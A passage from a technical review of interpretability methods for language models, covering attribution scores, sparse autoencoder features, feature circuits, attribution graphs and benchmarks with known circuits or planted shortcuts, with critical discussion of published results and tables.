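A random subspace of the same size would be a useful control for two reasons. First, the language subspace has at most one dimension per language, out of 4,096, so the semantic part is almost the whole vector. It would probably still promote "Dutch" if the researchers had removed a few random directions instead. Second, DePass's softmax rule assigns credit even to a part that does nothing. A random subspace might also promote "nicht" and "die" after a German prompt, because later neurons add those words and the rule divides the neurons' output among the parts.

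An intervention would test whether the model uses the subspace. The tester could replace the language part of an English prompt's representation with that of its French translation. If the subspace controls the language of the answer, the model should switch from "Dutch" to "néerlandais", and the same swap in a random subspace should change nothing. Even then, the tester would need to check that the swap doesn't work through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use.

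*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses controls of this kind. It edits a model's activations along directions from probes and compares the effect on the model's judgement with the effects of random directions and of directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled labels show what the same training procedure would produce if there were nothing to learn. Some effects of the real directions remained when the researchers edited activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its response.

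### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides thousands of directions, and DePass can trace each one back to the input. In a sentence about "climate change and urban planning", a feature labelled as responding to climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". DePass attributed 16.5 to "climate", only 0.6 to "change" itself, and negative amounts to some other words. Replacing "climate" with "social" should therefore turn the feature off at "change". Hong and colleagues present three such cases without intervening, although this would be easy to check.

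In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) changed SAE features in GPT-2 small to test whether the features' attribution scores predict the effects of changing them. The SAE had 32,768 features at layer 7, and the task was judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews.

1. They trained two probes to predict sentiment from the features at the last token. One was linear (76% accurate), and the other was a small neural network that used only 116 features (74%).
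2. They scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.
3. They raised each of the 116 features in turn and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The comparison run also passed through the SAE, so reconstruction error would not count as an effect.

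The scores describe the last token, but the original plan was to raise the feature at every token. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the test at the last token alone. The table gives rank correlations between scores and steering effects. "Size" ignores signs, "direction" includes them, and an asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe and scores | Size, all tokens | Size, last token | Direction, all tokens | Direction, last token |
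|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.24* | 0.26* | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Linear, probe weights | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.36* | 0.41* |
| Network, SHAP | 0.21 | 0.28* | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Network, Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.28* | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Network, gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

With steering at all tokens, 4 of 8 tests survived for the linear probe and 0 of 7 for the network. Matching the steering to the scores raised the network's count to 2 of 7. The probe's count is inflated because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are identical for a linear probe, so the paper counts one result three times. If each distinct test is counted once, 2 of 4 survived.

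None of the results held in ten random samples of 20 features. But samples that small can't detect a weak correlation reliably, and the average correlation for SHAP with the linear probe was 0.26, close to the value for all 116 features. The relationship between the size of the scores and the size of the effects seems to be real but weak.

The poor results for direction probably have a simpler cause than a failure of SHAP. For the linear probe, the averaged score of feature $j$ is

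$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean activation over the 2,000 sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews. Suppose the weight is 2 and the means are 0.28 and 0.30, which gives a score of −0.04. Another background sample might have had a mean of 0.26, and the score would then have been +0.04. The sign is mostly sampling noise, so it can't predict the direction of an effect. The raw weight doesn't have this problem, and it predicted direction best.

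For the linear probe, SHAP scores computed for a single sentence matched the effects of ablation better than scores averaged across sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the mean directional correlation was 0.14 for the sentence's own scores and −0.31 for the averaged scores. Even 0.14 is low, but the scores explain the probe's output, while the test measures GPT-2's output. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose to measure GPT-2's output because people want to use the features to explain the language model. Measuring the probe's output as well would have shown whether the scores explained the probe poorly or the probe relied on features that GPT-2 doesn't use.

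In the network, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the steering effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time (chance is 50%). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position could also explain the gap, because they read the features at the last token, and the added clause always came just before it, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

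### Feature circuits and their error nodes

We can avoid the mismatch between probe and model by scoring features on the model's own output. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream, estimated each feature's effect with gradients, and kept the features with the largest effects.

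An SAE never reproduces a vector perfectly. Marks and colleagues write the vector as

$$x = \hat x + \epsilon(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction from features and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Dropping the error would change the model under study. They therefore keep it as an extra node in the circuit, with its own score, so that the features and errors together give exactly the original vector.

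To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its mean and calculated the same faithfulness ratio as MIB. They tested only from layer 2 onward because earlier layers mostly handle particular words, and the test sentences used different ones. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Removing a few feature nodes from the full model also destroyed its performance, whereas it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same.

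The node counts make the feature circuits look smaller than they are, because each error node contains everything the SAE missed at that point but counts as only one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP blocks did less harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the model depends partly on information that nobody can interpret.

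The circuit they interpreted in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", was also smaller than the circuits that explain most of the behaviour. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, a figure that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. The explanation of how the model tracks the subject's number may be right, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

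A practical test gives stronger evidence that the features do what their labels suggest. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender in place of profession. A person inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy for profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with the subject's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 features chosen by their measured effect on gender predictions did no better. Like the truthfulness test, this test measures a benefit and not the scores themselves, but it is more specific, because removing random features would be unlikely to raise accuracy for profession while lowering it for gender.

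### Attribution graphs and the substitute model

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a substitute model that is easier to trace.

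The substitute for an 18-layer research model, using its largest transcoder, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still gives about 50%. Agreement depends heavily on the model and the prompts, so researchers should measure it on the prompts they plan to explain. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the paper's own task.

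To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalisation, then add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. The result matches the original model exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it. The match also doesn't measure the transcoder's quality. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce an exact match, because its error terms would contain the MLP blocks' entire output.

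A more useful measure is how much of the graph depends on the errors. Suppose the logit for "Paris" gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the word "France" and 20% from another error node. The completeness score, which averages the share of each important node's input that isn't error, is 0.8. The replacement score, which counts only paths that lead back to the prompt, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On one real prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their replacement score was probably lower because their paths have more steps, and error can contribute at each one.

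Sometimes the errors hide the computation of interest. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't be used to explain why the model refused.

### Testing a graph by perturbing the model

A graph with few errors can still be wrong about the original model, because the transcoder may reach the same values in a different way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the graph primarily explains the substitute. In a possible example from Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, so its graph would hide this mutual reinforcement even if it occurs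 in the model.

They therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. First they calculated how much each node should influence every other one. If $A$ holds the absolute edge weights, scaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

They then ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than the direct edge to the output did.

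*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that direct contributions can be misleading. It studies whether a model can detect a concept that researchers inject into its activations. Ablating the 200 features that most directly promoted the answer "Yes" made no measurable difference, but ablating fewer than 200 features with negative direct contributions cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

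However, the 0.72 correlation doesn't show how well the graph predicts indirect effects, because it pools them with direct effects and ignores signs. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because with attention frozen, a change to one feature reaches the next through fixed weights. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, so only the effect on C tests the graph.

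A broader test compared how the two models' internal states changed after the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors then grew from layer to layer, and the size of the changes became much less accurate than their direction, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

The case studies look better than this, partly because the researchers could choose favourable settings. They usually reversed a group of features instead of setting it to zero, and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. On the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92. These experiments support the claim that the model handles the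 last digit separately, but not the exact strengths in the graph.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a larger check, comparing edge weights with the effects of 36,000 interventions on 300 conversations, using three types of feature. The signs matched on nearly every edge overall, and on at least 95% of edges in each graph. The correlations between weight and effect fell as conversations grew longer, which is consistent with the approximation leaving out more interactions. The check covered only the 40 strongest edges in each graph, so it can reveal false connections but not missing ones.

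Like the graphs, perturbation tests with frozen attention don't show how the model computes its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for the letter B in the prompt, but did not explain how the model had picked out 1945. The model seems to do this by directing its attention to the right option. Because the perturbation experiments hold attention at its original values, they could confirm every edge in such a graph without revealing that the main step is missing.

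## Tests where the right answer is known

If researchers already know what a model relies on, they can compare attribution scores with that known answer, without removing or swapping anything. Nobody knows everything a large language model relies on, so researchers choose a task where grammar determines which word should matter, or they train a model to depend on a feature they picked. The reliability of either test depends on how strong the evidence is that the model actually relies on that word or feature.

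### Grammar as the answer key

After "The officers that love the skater", a model should prefer "smile" to "smiles" because the subject is "officers". Arras and colleagues used such sentences to test attribution scores. They explained the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form, and counted the subject as the word that should score highest. The test has about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all of the opposite grammatical number to the subject, like "skater" in the example. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get it wrong, and the researchers scored only sentences that the model got right.

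The test compared three decomposition methods with two gradient methods. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a subject token was among the two highest-scored tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
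| Gradient (size only) | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Random scores do worse on BERT because it reads the whole sentence, while the other models see only the words before the verb. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why. In their example heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the start-of-text marker, which would take up one of the top two places and may partly explain the difference.

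They also used three other scoring rules:

- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 if a subject token ranks first, 1/2 if the best one ranks second, and so on.
- Relevance mass is the share of all positive scores that falls on the subject.
- Per-token accuracy counts a token as correct if its score is positive inside the subject, or zero or negative outside it.

The first two mostly agree with the table, though LRP narrowly beats ALTI-Logit on relevance mass for GPT-2 small (0.367 to 0.342). Per-token accuracy was a poor rule, since random scores get 0.50 and no decomposition method got above 0.45. The plain gradient got 0.04 on BERT because its scores here are magnitudes, which are never negative, so it fails on every token outside the subject.

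Mistakes in the answer key can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier version of this test, by other researchers, marked the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 with that key and 0.81 with the corrected one. The corrected key comes from an automatic parser, so it still contains some errors.

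A more basic problem is that the test assumes the model uses the word that grammatically determines the verb's number. In the example, "love" is plural too, so a model could infer "smile" from "love" without looking at "officers". A method that correctly reported this would be marked wrong. The nouns of opposite number rule out one wrong strategy, but not this one. The test therefore partly measures plausibility, and ICE's comparison with human highlights found almost no relation between plausibility and faithfulness. Changing "officers" to "officer" and checking whether the model's preferred verb changes would show which sentences have the correct expected answer.

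### Planting a decisive word

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made the key true by training. They took ordinary text classification data, such as film reviews, and added 20% more examples containing new, meaningless tokens that determined the label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
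- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

Two accuracy checks test whether the model uses the shortcut. On new texts that all contain the shortcut, the models trained with it were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly fell.

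These checks are much stronger evidence than grammar, but for the token in context they don't show that the model uses the third token. Every text in the special test set contains that token, so a model that ignored it and read only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. To discourage this, the researchers added lone special tokens to some ordinary training examples without changing the label. Measuring accuracy on such examples would show whether this worked.

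The table gives each method's precision on short film reviews, which is the percentage of its top-ranked tokens that are shortcut tokens. This covers the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two tokens for the others.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
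| Gradient, mean of entries | 28 | 23 | 28 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

On BERT, scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector is close to perfect, while averaging the vector's entries finds fewer than half of the tokens. Integrated Gradients is just as sensitive to the choice of blank input. The tests used mask tokens for BERT, and switching to padding tokens cut the method's precision on the ordered pair from 71% to 14%. Success on the easiest shortcut also doesn't reliably predict success on the others. For the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient × input found all of the single-token shortcuts but only 35% of the tokens in the context version.

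Bastings and colleagues recommend using the gradient's length to find simple shortcuts in BERT. This advice needs a new test before it is applied to decoder models, because in the agreement test the same kind of score did well on BERT but barely beat random scores on Llama. A planted shortcut is also unusually easy to find, since one or two tokens determine the prediction. Most predictions depend on many words with moderate effects, and finding one dominant word doesn't show that a method can divide credit among many.

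### Training a model around a circuit

For components, one source of known answers is Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a Transformer's weights. The circuit is known because the program specifies it. But most weights in a compiled model are zero, so it is a poor substitute for a trained model.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new models to copy the internal steps of compiled ones. They assigned each step of the compiled program to a component of the new model, such as an attention head, and trained the model on three goals.

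1. When they swap the value of a circuit component between two inputs, the output should match the program's output after the corresponding swap.
2. When they swap the value of a component outside the circuit, the output should stay correct.
3. With no swap, the output should be correct.

An earlier method used only the first and third goals, which let components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The second goal largely prevents this. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

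When the circuit is known, testers can evaluate a ranking of edges by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Suppose the circuit edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and the others score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The circuit edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores should average 0.5.

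AUROC can be high even when a method ranks an important edge too low. If 10 of a model's 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, and a method ranks nine of them at the top and the tenth in the middle, the AUROC is about 0.95. But small circuits built from that ranking would lack an edge that may be necessary for the task.

### The same methods on built and ordinary models

Mueller and colleagues trained an IOI model by this procedure for MIB, so we can compare AUROC on a known circuit with CMD, MIB's measure of how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's. Higher AUROC and lower CMD are better. Both CMD columns are for IOI.

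| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
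| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP-IG on activations does well in every test, but two other methods rank differently depending on whether the circuit is known. Information flow routes match EAP-IG on inputs when the circuit is known, but barely beat random edges on Qwen. Exact edge patching has the best score on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC on the known circuit.

Small AUROC differences, such as 0.81 versus 0.71, are probably weak evidence about which attribution method is better, because they come from a single trained model on which random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5. Arad and colleagues' table for the 2025 competition gives no AUROC for the new entries, so we can't tell whether the later gains on CMD and CPR would carry over to a known circuit.

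Mueller and colleagues gave two reasons for exact patching's uneven results: it used fewer examples, and it tests one edge at a time. Both could apply here too, and the second is plausible for this model. In InterpBench's IOI model, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer of four heads, and training swaps the layer as a unit. If MIB's model was built the same way, heads in a layer could hold copies of the same information. Patching an edge from one head would then have little effect, because the other heads would still supply that information.

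But neither reason fully explains a score of 0.28. Noise from too few examples, or effects too small to measure, should move the score towards 0.5. A score far below 0.5 suggests that the ranking contains information but in the wrong order, since reversing it would give 0.72. This could happen if the AUROC used signed scores and most circuit edges had negative ones, which would rank those edges last. With only one model, the score could also be due to chance.

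The result also conflicts with InterpBench's own comparison on 16 small models, where ACDC did best. ACDC also measures exact effects, but it works backwards from the output, permanently removing each edge whose removal makes little difference and testing the remaining edges without it. This catches some joint effects that MIB's exact patching misses. EAP, which did reasonably well on MIB's trained model, was clearly the worst method on these 16. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output. EAP-IG did not have this problem, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

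The results for information flow routes are easier to explain. The method scores edges by similarity, so it can give a high score to a large contribution that doesn't affect the answer. In a small model trained for one task, a large contribution probably serves that task, but in GPT-2 or Qwen it may serve something else or be the same on every prompt. The two measures also differ, since a good AUROC requires most circuit edges to rank fairly high, while a good CMD requires the selected edges to work together.

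AUROC also lacks CMD's bias towards methods that use counterfactual values. EAP scores slightly higher on AUROC with mean values than with counterfactual values, 0.78 to 0.73.

### Errors in a trained key

Training a model to use a known circuit makes that circuit a much more reliable answer key than a guess, but not an exact one. On InterpBench's main models, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and the largest effect was 9%. But in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, replacing the median component outside the circuit with zeros changed the output 75% of the time.

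Gupta and colleagues note that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Both readings are reasonable. The second training goal allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove but swapping would not. The answer key therefore shows which components matter under swapping, and a method based on zeroing could be marked wrong even if it correctly identifies which components matter under zeroing.

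Replacing everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test. With mean values as the replacements, accuracy on classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For one model that outputs a number, the fraction of x's so far, accuracy fell to 0% with an allowed error of 0.05, but was 84% with an allowed error of 0.25.

The answer key can also include components that don't matter. In one model that repeats its input, swapping at least one component of the official circuit had no effect. A method would be scored lower for correctly leaving this component out.

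### Known directions and planted variables

Tests with known answers are newer for subspaces. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activation vectors by adding known directions, so testers know which directions are active in each vector. Its standard version has 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some directions tend to occur together, some are special cases of others, and a few are far more common than the rest, as researchers expect in language models.

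*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this data to check whether the usual SAE scores track how well an SAE recovers the true features. It measures recovery in two ways. The first pairs each learned direction with a true direction and averages their cosine similarities. The second checks whether each learned feature is active on the same samples as its best match. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work in which the two kinds of measure favoured different levels of sparsity.

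The main finding so far is that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering few of the true directions. In one synthetic test covered by that survey, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. *SynthSAEBench* found that one type of SAE improved its reconstruction by using overlaps between true directions without learning the directions themselves. An attribution score for an SAE feature may therefore describe a mixture of directions that the model never uses as a unit.

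Some concepts may occupy several dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, each in its own subspace. Sparse autoencoders captured these subspaces best at intermediate sparsity.

These datasets can show whether a method finds the directions that generated the data. They include no model that turns the activations into an output, so they can't show whether the method correctly scores a direction's contribution to an output.

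Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, plant a known algorithm in a pretrained model, GPT-2 Large. They compile a program with Tracr, then fine-tune GPT-2 so that a linear map of its residual stream reproduces the compiled model's variables. During training, they also take the last layer they align and replace everything outside the subspace used by this map with values from another example, so the answer has to come from that subspace. Another training objective keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text almost unchanged.

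The edited models were 99.9% accurate at checking brackets, 99.2% at counting a letter and 95.0% at addition. Adding noise to the planted subspace did much more damage than adding noise along random directions, so the models use that subspace. On unfamiliar inputs, accuracy was 98.5% for bracket strings three times as long, but fell to 2.8% for counting in longer strings and 0.9% for four-digit sums. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the models don't represent the same variables far from their training data. Their models could serve as a benchmark for attribution methods, but only on inputs close to those used in training.

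### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their InterpBench models are realistic. They trained ordinary models of the same size on the same tasks, removed the parts that ACDC rejected at various thresholds, and compared the resulting accuracies. The correlation with the ordinary models was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for compiled ones. The InterpBench models' weights were also distributed far more like those of an ordinary model. But the ordinary models were tiny and each did only one task, so these results are weak evidence about Llama.

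The circuit in GPT-2 small is much less distinct from the rest of the model than the one in InterpBench's IOI model. In the InterpBench model, swapping a typical circuit component changed the answer about 99% of the time, and swapping one outside the circuit almost never did. For the published IOI circuit in GPT-2, the average effects were 2.8% inside and 0.9% outside, excluding the first MLP block, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A method that can tell circuit components from the others in InterpBench may therefore fail to do so in GPT-2, where the boundary of the circuit is itself uncertain.

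Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in such simple models won't be faithful on advanced ones. EAP's results cast doubt on this. It did badly on the 16 benchmark models, apparently because of tiny gradients that the models' training may have caused, but on ordinary Llama-3.1-8B it had a CMD of 0.01 for IOI. That doesn't prove that EAP found the true circuit in Llama, but its failure on the small models may be due more to how they were trained than to EAP itself.

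A failure on a built model is most informative when the tester can identify its cause and check whether ordinary models share it. If the cause is small gradients, the tester only needs to measure the gradients in both models. Gupta and colleagues also suggest training each model to contain many circuits, which would test whether a method can find the right one when the same components serve several tasks.
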